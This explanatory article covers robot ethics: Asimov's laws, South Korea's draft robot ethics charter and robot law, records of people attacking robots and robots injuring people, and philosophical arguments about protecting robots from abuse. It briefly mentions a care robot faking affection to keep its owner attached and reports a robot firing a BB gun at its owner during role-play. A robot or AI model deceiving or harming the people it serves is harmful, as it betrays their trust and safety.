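# Programmed ethical standards for robots: preventing harm to people and abuse of machines

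## Where did the idea of programming ethics for both robots and people come from?

Programmed ethical standards for robots are rules or values that designers build into a robot's software to limit what it may do, or to decide which aim comes first when two conflict. The idea came from fiction in the 1940s. The South Korean government took it up as policy in March 2007, when it announced a code of ethics meant to stop robots from harming people and people from abusing robots. Some of the code's standards were to be programmed into the robots.

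A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves. A chatbot is not a robot because it has no body, although the same kind of AI model can run either. Harm to people includes more than physical injury. For example, a care robot can harm people by faking affection to keep its owner attached, or by filming the bathroom. Robot abuse is deliberate mistreatment of a robot by a person, such as hitting it, blocking its way, insulting it or damaging it. The term does not imply that the robot feels anything.

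A standard is programmed if the robot's own software applies it. For example, "Do not enter a bedroom without permission" is a programmed standard if the navigation program checks it before each move, but it is advice to the owner if it appears only in the owner's manual.

### Asimov's Three Laws

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or stand by while one comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless an order would break the First. The Third requires it to preserve itself unless doing so would break either of the other two. *Pandora's box*, an editorial in a robotics journal, notes that Asimov credited John W. Campbell with formalising the laws in 1940 (Loughlin, 2007).

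The order of Asimov's laws matters as much as their content, because a robot must put obedience above self-preservation. It must walk into a furnace if someone tells it to and nobody else is at risk. It may step away from a man with a hammer, but not if he orders it to stand still. The Third Law therefore protects the robot from accidents and its own carelessness, but hardly at all from a person who wants to damage it and knows how to give it an order. None of the three laws places a duty on that person.

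*Development Plan of Safety Management on Intelligent Robot* (Joo, 2011) draws on work by South Korea's standards agency to translate the three laws of robotics into engineering requirements. The First Law becomes collision avoidance, speed limits, and a body without sharp edges or gaps that trap fingers. The Second becomes an emergency stop that takes priority over other functions, and controls that people can easily use. The Third becomes a frame strong enough to survive a fall, and security against unauthorised users. The robot does not need to understand harm to meet these requirements, but they cover only the dangers the designer anticipated. The security requirement also has some bearing on abuse, since it treats a person who breaks into the robot's network as a threat to the robot.

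Asimov later added a law that protects humanity as a whole and takes precedence over the others. Joo, a professor of police and security studies, disliked this change. Allowing a robot to harm one person for the sake of a larger group also provides a rationale for harming people in the interest of a state, and Joo thought the makers of military and security robots might use it.

### The charter of 2007

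By the early 2000s, roboticists had begun to discuss the matter at conferences. Gianmarco Veruggio proposed a field called roboethics in 2002, and a symposium in Sanremo, Italy, formally introduced the name in 2004. In the account that Joo follows, roboethics concerns the conduct of the people who design, make and use robots, not a morality for machines. A declaration at a robot congress in Fukuoka, Japan, that year described the next generation of robots as partners that would live alongside people.

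South Korea's plan combined rules for machines with rules for people. The Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy called it the Robot Ethics Charter and promised to finish it within the year. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that it would cover the development of robotics, its ethical boundaries, the ethics of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. National Geographic News's *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) and Engadget's *S.Korean robots to get ethics... and a gun* both reported that ethical standards would be programmed into the robots. National Geographic News also described rules to protect the data that robots collect and to make each machine identifiable and traceable. Much of the press expected the charter to resemble Asimov's laws, which The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For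 Robots* called a sort of Hippocratic oath for androids.

Accounts differ on who was drafting South Korea's ethical code for robots. *South Korea Drafting Robotic Laws* (The Future of Things, 2007) listed five drafters, including futurists and a science-fiction writer. In May, Reuters reported twelve in *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007), and described them as scientists, doctors and psychologists. A later AFP report, published in Dawn as *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*, also gave twelve, but included robot developers and named Kim Dae-Won, a professor at Myongji University, as the leader. The team may have grown, or the first count may have been wrong.

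Kim Dae-Won told AFP that "robot ethics are part of human ethics", which puts the charter closer to Veruggio than to Asimov. AFP reported that the charter's main considerations were to keep people in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data robots acquire, and let anyone identify and trace a machine. Military robots were to have separate rules, which was a large exception because South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun, intended for the border with North Korea, the year before.

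The case for protecting robots came most plainly from a different Kim, the roboticist Jong-Hwan Kim. He argued in The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* that robots will have internal states of their own, such as motivation and emotion, so people should not abuse them and should look after them as they do pets. His argument is about future robots, and it needs the further premise, which he did not supply, that such states give a machine moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. A program can hold a variable called "fear" that makes a robot back away from a raised arm, but this does not show that anything in the robot is afraid. The charter's drafters would have needed a position on whether internal states of that kind give a machine moral status. Critics quoted in the same article dismissed such efforts as "technological correctness gone mad".

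Other objections were practical. Cheon Joon-suck, a student at Sogang University in Seoul, told Reuters that restraints adopted before anyone had built advanced robots would slow the technology down. Kim Jae-jin, a fellow student, disagreed, thinking that a code of ethics might reassure people because films had taught them to expect a future ruined by machines. Min Young-Gi, a manager at the manufacturers' association, did not oppose a charter but told AFP, in the report Dawn carried, that the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". The association's members had just agreed to supply 8,000 networked robots to a chain of nursery schools. A company doing that wants specific limits, such as how fast an arm may move near a four-year-old, which a statement about coexistence does not provide.

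The government had commercial motives too. The ministry official in charge of robots said the proposed charter showed a determination to "secure the upper hand" in service robots. The government wanted a robot in every home, by 2013 according to one report and by 2020 according to another. An ethics code would help prepare the public for these robots, and the government planned to print the charter in elementary-school textbooks.

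### What the draft contained

The ministry produced a draft in 2007. Joo presents its seven short chapters in Korean, and an English translation follows.

| Chapter | Subject | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Goal | To confirm human-centred ethical norms, so that people and robots can live and prosper together |
| 2 | Common principles | People and robots must uphold each other's dignity of life, and the ethics of information and engineering |
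| 3 | People | People must judge and decide in a good way whenever they make or use robots |
| 4 | Robots | Robots, as friends, helpers and companions who obey human commands, must not injure people |
| 5 | Manufacturers | Makers must build robots that preserve human dignity, and have duties to recycle robots and protect information |
| 6 | Users | Users must respect robots as friends of people, and may not illegally modify or misuse them |
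| 7 | Implementation | National and local government must take effective measures to realise the charter's spirit |

Chapter 4 combines Asimov's First and Second Laws in one sentence but leaves out their ranking, so a programmer would not know what the robot should do when a command conflicts with a person's safety. It also omits the duty to prevent harm that the robot did not cause. None of the seven chapters has a counterpart to the Third Law, so the robot has no instruction to protect itself. Chapter 6 leaves its protection to the user.

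The ban in Chapter 6 may also be narrower than English-language coverage suggested. The Korean word in the draft is *namyong*, which usually means misuse or excessive use, as of a drug or official power. Korean has another word, *hakdae*, for cruelty to a child or an animal. Respecting robots as friends suggests kindness, but the ban is on tampering and misuse.

In *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, Hwang and Park (2020) sorted the contents of seven South Korean codes of AI ethics by topic. They found that the 2007 draft covered human control and limits on the technology's purposes but, despite being about preventing harm, had no provisions on preparing for malfunctions or preventing discrimination. Joo judged the draft far too weak to guarantee safety and also too centred on people, with little thought for what robots might one day be owed. These two criticisms conflict, and a short charter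 was unlikely to satisfy both.

### From charter to statute

In March 2008 South Korea passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008). Its subject is industrial policy, but it gave the charter a legal footing. Article 2 defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its environment for itself, discerns circumstances and moves on its own. It also defines the charter as a "code of conduct" for people who develop, manufacture and use such robots. The code is meant to prevent harmful effects, "such as destruction of social order", that might follow as robots become more capable, and to ensure that robots improve people's lives.

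That definition addresses only people. It omits the standards that were to be programmed into the machines, which had made the 2007 announcement so striking. A developer might still follow the charter by writing some rule into a robot's software, but the duty would belong to the developer.

Article 18 then provides that the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter, which leaves it free not to issue one. But the Act requires the government to prepare measures to spread the charter, and Article 5 requires each five-year plan for the robot industry to address how to put it into practice. Article 18 sets no penalty for a breach.

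Joo reports that a presidential decree requires the charter to cover the ethical direction of robot technology, and the values and guidelines for conduct that people should follow when they develop, make and use robots. The minister must first consult other ministries and robotics organisations, and must publish the charter without delay once it is complete.

South Korea's robot ethics charter probably never got past the draft stage. In 2008 the ministry then responsible for industry held the country's first workshop on robot ethics, in Seoul. The participants agreed that the work was necessary, but they left open whether a robot is simply a machine or something closer to a new species, how far anyone should ascribe morality to it, and how a charter would fit with people's existing norms and with different religions. They concluded that expert research and public agreement had to come first,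 and the ministry put enactment off to the medium or long term. Three years later Joo was still urging the government to proceed. The references of *A Study on the Korean Ethical Guideline of Autonomous Vehicles* include a 2017 article by Korean scholars on the necessity and contents of such a charter. In 2020 Hwang and Park still listed the document as a draft. They dated it to March 2007, although Reuters reported that the task force was still at work that May.

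It is unclear whether the government has issued a charter since 2020, but the legal provisions for one are still in place. The Act (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025) retains Article 18, alongside newer rules on safety certification and insurance for outdoor robots, and the decree (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024) provides for an advisory committee on robot ethics. Meanwhile, the government has moved on to AI in general. In August 2026 its ministries jointly issued the *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), a set of common values for everyone involved in developing and using AI.

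### What a program can reach

The vagueness of the draft and the caution of the ministry explain much of this history. But the plan also treated harm by robots and abuse of robots as two halves of one problem, open to one kind of remedy. Better drafting would not have fixed this flaw, because a programmer can make a robot stop when a child steps in front of it but can't program the child to stop kicking the robot.

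Code can only change what the robot does next. The robot might protest, back away, call its owner or shut down, but the child may not care. The law applies to people directly. It can forbid and punish, but it mostly acts after the event, and only if somebody can show who did what. Identification and traceability, one of the aims reported in 2007, is therefore more important than it seemed at the time, because a robot's software can keep the records needed for a case against a person.

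Even the ethical standards programmed into robots depend on people. An owner with the right tools can remove a standard that the manufacturer installed, so Chapter 6 of the draft prohibited users from illegally modifying robots.

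## How do people and robots actually harm each other today?

People usually harm robots on purpose, but most of the harm robots do to people is accidental. Safety researchers have decades of official records on industrial robots that injured workers, while anyone studying how often people attack robots has to rely on news reports, videos and a few field studies.

### Attacks on robots

The best-known case of people abusing a robot is hitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot that relied on strangers to carry it. In 2015, after it had covered thousands of miles, vandals in Philadelphia stripped it, pulled it apart and beheaded it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports an outpouring of public support afterwards.

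Attacks on driverless cars are more dangerous because there may be people inside. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, started testing in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Over the next two years, people there attacked its cars at least two dozen times. They threw rocks, slashed a tyre, pointed a gun, tried to run cars off the road and threatened the occupants.

By 2026, the usual targets of attacks on robots were delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carry restaurant orders along the pavement. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a year in which people in American cities kicked them and tipped them over. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the ground in a video that drew nearly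 2.5 million views. *Why are people attacking food delivery robots?* (Knutsson, 2026) also reports attacks in Philadelphia. The robots are easy targets because they cannot get up after falling over. One passer-by in Los Angeles set a robot back on its wheels and three hours later found a man kicking the same robot on another corner.

A list of incidents doesn't show how common they are. Nobody seems to publish a count of attacks on delivery robots, and a count would mean little without the number of trips completed without an attack. The operating companies are best placed to know both numbers.

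A small study, *Too good to be true* (2024), compared how members of the public treated Nao, a small humanoid robot with cookies to give away, and a person in the same role. Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot. Nine touched it uninvited, and eight of those pressed its power button repeatedly. Nobody stole from the person or touched them uninvited.

People insult robots more often than they hit them. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites earlier work in which verbal abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of people's comments to artificial agents. That term includes chatbots, so the range is not specific to robots.

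### Why people do it

Children have given the clearest answers about why people abuse robots. In a shopping centre in Osaka, a robot called Robovie 2 asked people in its way to step aside. Groups of children blocked it on purpose, insulted it (one called it an idiot eight times) and sometimes punched and kicked it. Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot, including through physical contact, and obtained 23 usable interviews with five- to nine-year-olds. Most had done it because they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed it. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like, and half believed that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it.

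These answers count against the simple explanation that children hit robots because they take them for objects. But 23 is a small sample, and the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. If the children who walked past also thought it human-like, that perception can't explain why only some children kick it. A six-year-old answering an adult's questions about hurting a robot may also say what the adult seems to want to hear.

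The presence of other people also affects abuse. In the shopping centre, children abused the robot mainly when they were in groups with no adult nearby, so the researchers programmed it to head for taller people. The men in Sacramento had a camera and an audience of millions, so showing off was probably part of their motive too.

Some adults who interfere with robots are curious. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of motorised litter bins, describes people covering a robot's camera to see how it would respond. From the camera feed alone, this looks the same as an attempt to stop the robot from seeing. When Nao said "Do not touch me" in the cookie experiment, two people left quickly, but most of the others found the warning funny and touched the robot more, until the experimenters stepped in.

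Other people attack robots because they object to the owner or to what the robot records. In 2017 an animal-welfare charity in San Francisco deployed a security robot outside its premises, and homeless people nearby accused it of harassing them. Somebody put a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and spread barbecue sauce on its sensors, which suggests an objection to surveillance as well as anger at the charity. *Food Delivery Robots In Illinois Accused Of Scanning People's Faces* (Charles, 2026) reports lawsuits in Chicago alleging that delivery robots collect facial scans and that AI companies receive the data, both without consent, though nobody has shown that such lawsuits motivated the people who kick robots.

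Fear for jobs is the oldest motive for attacking or obstructing machines. The Luddites, English textile workers of the nineteenth century, smashed machines that threatened their trade. Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026) describes how Philadelphia police arrested a retired professor for blocking a delivery robot to protest the replacement of human couriers.

It is hard to tell from an attack on a robot why someone did it. The Sacramento men captioned their video "Protecting the world from AI", which could be sincere or a joke. Some people may have no reason specific to robots, since *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* links insulting robots to a wider antisocial tendency. Nobody appears to have interviewed the attackers of 2026 as Nomura's team interviewed children, so any ranking of their motives is guesswork.

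### Injuries at work

Industrial robots have the longest record of harming people, but researchers have to find it in records that agencies keep for other purposes. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched official descriptions of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", because the injury codes have no separate category for robots. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, similarly searched insurance claims. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used reports of severe injuries to the federal safety regulator. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, used South Korean accident statistics and investigation reports.

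| Study | What it counted | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layne | Deaths at work, United States | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | Severe accidents, United States | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims |
| Lee and colleagues | Accidents that injured workers, South Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents |

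Robot-related deaths are rare in the United States, at fewer than two a year. In 78% of the 41 deaths studied, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance, often while freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case that Layne describes, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed the worker. The country's first robot-related death was at a car plant in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a man. The arm carried on working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

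Most injuries are far less serious. In Ohio, 85% of claims involved medical treatment alone or no more than a week off work. Sanders and colleagues found finger amputations and fractures, but their records contain only severe cases. The annual number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed. They could not calculate a rate per robot because they had no count of the robots in use, but robots were spreading through industry at the time, which makes the fall more impressive.

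The Ohio total also includes injuries that few people would describe as harm by a robot. About a fifth of the claims were for strains and similar injuries, such as those from lifting robot parts, and 19% involved a robot that was powered off. But the total may also miss some injuries, because the state fund covers only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers.

Nobody in the United States seems to keep a running total of deaths involving robots. *Robotics in the Workplace*, the CDC's overview page, still gives 41 deaths up to 2017.

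### Robots among the public

Records of harm are sparser outside factories. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports nine injuries, while the city's transport company said up to nine. Starship said its software misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle lights, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's online catalogue of incidents. The company rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

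Other collisions have led to legal action, though the claims are still only allegations. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) reports a suit by a parking attendant who says a Starship robot knocked her down at Arizona State University in autumn 2023. *Delivery robot disaster* (Weiss, 2026) adds her allegation that the robot unexpectedly backed into her and left her with "severe and permanent injuries". *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey man who plans to sue after a robot allegedly struck him on his bicycle.

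Delivery robots can also block sidewalks. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several robots from the company Coco rerouted at the same moment one morning and bunched together on the sidewalk. A cluster like this could leave someone in a wheelchair with no way past. There seems to be no official count of such obstructions, or of collisions between delivery robots and pedestrians.

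The evidence on humanoid and similar robots is limited to isolated incidents. In Cologne, Germany, a 16-year-old girl told police that on 10 October 2026 a four-foot robot had grabbed her buttocks and made thrusting motions against her. Police seized the robot and arrested a 16-year-old boy and a 19-year-old man on suspicion of operating it, Daily Tribune reports. Officers were examining the suspects' phones to learn whether either had controlled its movements.

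In 2025, a robot called Max in the United States fired a BB gun at its owner during a role-play scenario, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). ZDNet Korea produced the article with AI and gives almost no detail, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the event itself.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the only kind of robot whose record anyone can compare with that of people doing the same job. Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

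| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, although the crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file. Human drivers don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that analysts also see a limitation in the cars driving only on pre-mapped urban roads.

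The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found that Waymo cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, very close to the company's figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the Waymo cars had 4% more crashes, though the sample was small.

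The two comparisons are not fully independent, because both rely on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Other companies don't release theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. A low crash rate also doesn't show that ethical rules in the software are working. David Harkey, the institute's president, pointed out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Some of the gain may come from replacing drivers who are drunk or tired.

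### Accident, malfunction, misuse and choice

The causes of robot injuries matter as much as their frequency. In an accident, the robot works as its designers intended, but a person is in the wrong place. In a malfunction, the robot does something they did not intend because a part fails or the software misreads its surroundings. An operator can also misuse a working robot to hurt someone. For the robot's own software to make a harmful choice, it would have to select an injurious action with accurate information and without anyone directing it to do so.

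Accidents dominate the workplace data. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 South Korean cases directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. The other 132 (36%) involved unsafe conditions, which can include malfunctions, poor guarding and other hazards, so malfunctions probably caused no more than about a third of the accidents. But the label "unsafe behaviour" places much of the blame on the worker. It does not explain why the machine could start with somebody inside, and Lee and colleagues argue that employers should look for the causes behind the behaviour.

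Malfunctions seem to matter more in the street, where a robot has to interpret traffic lights and strangers, but there are too few incidents to show what proportion of them malfunctions cause. Starship described the Tallinn incident as a malfunction. Coco's "deployment error" may also have been a malfunction, or a mistake by staff.

The Cologne case looks like misuse, if the police suspicions are right. The alleged face scanning in Chicago would also be misuse rather than malfunction, since a robot that records faces because its owner set it up that way is working as intended. Nobody has counted cases of either kind.

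None of these incidents has been shown to involve a harmful choice by a robot's software. The incident with Max comes closest, but a person had set up the role-play, and the published account has too little detail to show what the software was responding to. The lack of established cases is only mildly reassuring, because many industrial robots repeat programmed movements without making choices, and injury codes that don't identify robots can't show why one moved.

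### Which harms a programmed standard could reach

A standard in the software can prevent harm only if the software has enough information to recognise the danger and enough control to avoid it. Such a standard might have prevented the Cologne incident, since a robot could refuse to grab a person whatever its remote operator commands, provided that the operator can't remove the limit. A rule against firing at people could likewise hold during role-play. Software could also blur or delete faces, but the company that writes it may want the data itself, in which case somebody else would have to insist on the rule.

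Another rule would have done little to prevent the incident in Tallinn. Starship blamed a misread signal, so the robot presumably already had a rule against crossing on red. Better vision would help. An instruction to wait whenever the signal is doubtful would also help, but only if the software rates its reading as uncertain. If it classified an advertisement as a green light with high confidence, the robot would still cross.

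Deaths during maintenance are harder still to prevent through software. A robot can stop when its sensors detect a person, but maintenance sometimes involves cleaning those sensors. Layne recommends guarded enclosures, and cutting and locking off the power during such work, which prevents the robot from hitting anyone regardless of its programming.

A standard can remove some of what provokes people to attack robots. People have less reason to be angry at robots that keep the pavement clear and don't record faces, although a courier who fears losing their job will object to these robots too. A standard would do little to stop children who kick a robot to see how it reacts, and a livelier reaction might encourage them.

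## Why protect a machine from abuse?

Someone who kicks over a delivery robot harms its owner and perhaps a customer waiting for dinner. People disagree about whether the kick also harms the kicker's character, the people who watch, or the robot itself. Each of these possible harms is a separate reason to protect robots, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Property and the people who rely on it

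The least controversial reason is that a robot belongs to somebody. Laws against theft and damage already cover it, and judges can apply them without deciding what a robot is. Some people think this is enough. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of robot abuse and asked whether society should have rules to protect robots. One participant replied that robots "already have protection" under property law.

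Abuse of a robot can harm people other than its owner. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier research in a hospital where nurses on one ward arranged their work around a delivery robot, while nurses on another treated it badly and locked it away when they could. If such a robot carries medicines, patients suffer when it is out of use, and compensating the hospital for a damaged machine does not help them. This is a reason to punish someone who disables a medicine robot more heavily than someone who disables one carrying burritos.

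But property law lets owners do much as they like with their belongings. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020) imagines a man who owns a realistic robot dog that flinches and cries. He beats it with growing fury and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. Sparrow expects most readers to find this wrong even if the man bought the robot for that purpose. If they are right, something other than property rights must explain why it is wrong.

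### From Kant's animals to Darling's robots

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that animals have no moral status because they are not rational. He still condemned cruelty to them because he thought people who are insensitive to an animal's suffering are more likely to treat other people badly. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applied this argument to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012).

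Darling's case starts from anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to a machine, which people do with little prompting. The American military once tested a six-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time and crawling on with the rest. The colonel in command called off the test as inhumane. Makers of social robots, which are designed as companions, deliberately strengthen this tendency with faces, sounds and gestures. A small child may therefore see little difference between kicking a robot pet and kicking a cat. Darling observes that parents who stop the kicking do so partly to protect an expensive toy and partly to discourage behavior that would do harm elsewhere. A law against abusing social robots would discourage such behavior across society.

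Darling adds that animal-protection law already follows affection more than biology. Many Americans object to slaughtering horses for meat but not cows, and no biological difference explains this. People may likewise come to demand protection for robots they are fond of, whether or not the robots can feel anything. This is plausible as a prediction but weaker as a justification, because horses can suffer, and affection only explains why legislators noticed. Darling also acknowledges that a legal definition of "social robot" might miss machines like the mine-clearer or include too many others, and that a ban on abuse would restrict what owners may do with their property and could discourage investment.

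Her Kantian argument also depends on spillover, the supposed effect of how someone treats robots on how they treat people or animals. The direction of this effect is not obvious. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* contrasts "practice", in which insulting a chatbot makes a person more likely to insult people, with "relief", in which it releases the person's anger and they treat people better. If relief were the stronger effect, providing robots that people could safely beat might benefit the public. According to the article, the evidence so far favours practice.

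Sparrow doubts that this argument will persuade anyone who does not already accept it. Scholars have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour, and the two sides still scorn each other. He looks for a reason why cruelty to robots is wrong that would hold even if it did not change how people behave elsewhere.

### Vice without virtue

Sparrow finds a reason in virtue ethics, a tradition drawing on Aristotle that judges the character behind an action. On this view, someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot dog is already showing cruelty, whatever he does afterwards. Sparrow also describes a man with two robot butlers who speaks politely to the white one and swears at and beats the black one. He suspects that many people would call this racist without needing to predict how the man will treat his neighbours.

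Sparrow treats kindness to robots differently from cruelty. He sees nothing admirable in a person who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. He argues first that people judge a bungled attempt at murder to be nearly as bad as murder, but give much less credit for an attempt to help that never had a chance of working. Kindness to a robot has no such chance, because a robot can't benefit from it. Sparrow also argues that every virtue requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is worth doing and how the world works. A practically wise person knows that robots don't feel, whereas cruelty requires no wisdom. He allows an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes the robot for a real dog, and he accepts that a person who winces when a man kicks a robot dog may be showing real concern for dogs.

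The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied to Sparrow in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021). He argues that vice takes practical wisdom too, because a person who wants to hurt a robot must know its weak spots. Sparrow could answer that this is only know-how, and that wisdom includes knowing what is worth doing. Coeckelbergh also asks how much illusion it takes to spoil a virtue. Sparrow would find this harder to answer, because most people who pat a robot dog know that it is a robot.

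In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. They wrote 40 short stories about people's conduct towards robots, ranging from very bad to very good, and gave each of 146 American adults four stories of similar moral quality. The participants rated how virtuous the person in each story was and how permissible the action was. They praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty. The people in the kindest stories mostly scored between 7 and 9 for virtue on a ten-point scale.

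Those scores count against Sparrow's guess that his intuition is widely shared, but the formal test of symmetry is weak. Answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent with one another. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that researchers usually want above 0.7, was 0.288. Wang and colleagues infer symmetry because a cubic curve fitted the ratings best. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about its own point of inflection, wherever that lies, so the fit alone does not show that praise and blame balance around a neutral act. A survey also can't refute Sparrow's main claim, which is about what people ought to admire.

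### Looking for spillover

Nobody seems to have tested the Kantian claim directly. A direct test would randomly assign some people to abuse a lifelike robot and others to treat it normally, then record how both groups treated people or animals over the following weeks. An ethics committee might hesitate to approve it. The nearest experiments use software without a body, and none involves cruelty.

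The largest study is *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025). In two experiments, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, although a program made the moves in every case. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner, this time a real person. Participants who thought their first partner was a bot had 52% lower odds of cooperating with the new partner in the first experiment and 26% lower odds in the second, after allowing for how they had played earlier.

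In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner was also a bot, which might have explained the result. The second experiment removed that difference, and the effect remained. Participants who expected to play a bot reported less empathy for it beforehand, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation.

Participants also cooperated more with the new person if their earlier partner had copied their previous move each round, a strategy known as tit for tat, than if it had moved at random. Those whose partner had always betrayed them became less cooperative as the second game went on. These effects were about the same size whether participants believed the partner was a bot or a person. A programmer can therefore influence some of this spillover by making the machine cooperative, without controlling the person.

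In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) found something similar in two experiments with 1,261 participants. Participants all spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with the same AI model, but some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption that had supposedly come from somebody else. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it lower, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. They had also been more demanding with their partner, though not measurably less polite.

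Both results support a ban on cruelty to robots less directly than they may appear to. The experiments compared a supposed AI partner with a supposed human one, and neither tested having no partner. Contact with a person may therefore have made people kinder, rather than contact with a machine having made them harsher. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, the drop also followed games with cooperative bots. If the drop is a harm, it comes from dealing with bots at all, so a rule against kicking them would not prevent it. Both experiments measured behaviour within a single session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

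Other evidence shows that people's kindness or cruelty towards one target tends to match how they treat others, but not which causes which. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites a finding by Chernyak and Gary that children with a pet dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. If this is spillover, it runs from animals to robots, which is the opposite direction from the one Darling's argument needs. Darling told MIT Alumni that people with little empathic concern for others treated a robot differently from people with a lot, and, as the previous section described, people who insult robots tend to be antisocial in general. These findings fit Sparrow's view better than Kant's. Abusing a robot may reveal a character that somebody already has, in which case forbidding the abuse would not improve how they treat people.

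### The people who watch

Bystanders' distress is easier to demonstrate. Soon after the toy dinosaur Pleo went on sale in 2007, people posted videos of themselves "torturing" it, and Darling reports that some viewers were amused while others accused the makers of horrible cruelty. She later ran a workshop and asked participants to destroy toy robots. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, one reluctant man finally struck a toy with a hatchet, and the room fell silent for several seconds.

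Carlson and colleagues tested whether people react this way to any machine or especially to robots. Small groups chose supplies for a lifeboat, then dictated their choices to a Nao, the robot used in the cookie experiment, or to a laptop displaying a similar face. The machine always recorded two answers wrongly and apologised. An actor posing as a participant either responded neutrally or insulted it, with lines such as "This robot is stupid". Each of the four conditions had 20 people. Participants saw more mistreatment when the actor insulted the robot than when he insulted the laptop, and felt more sympathy for the robot.

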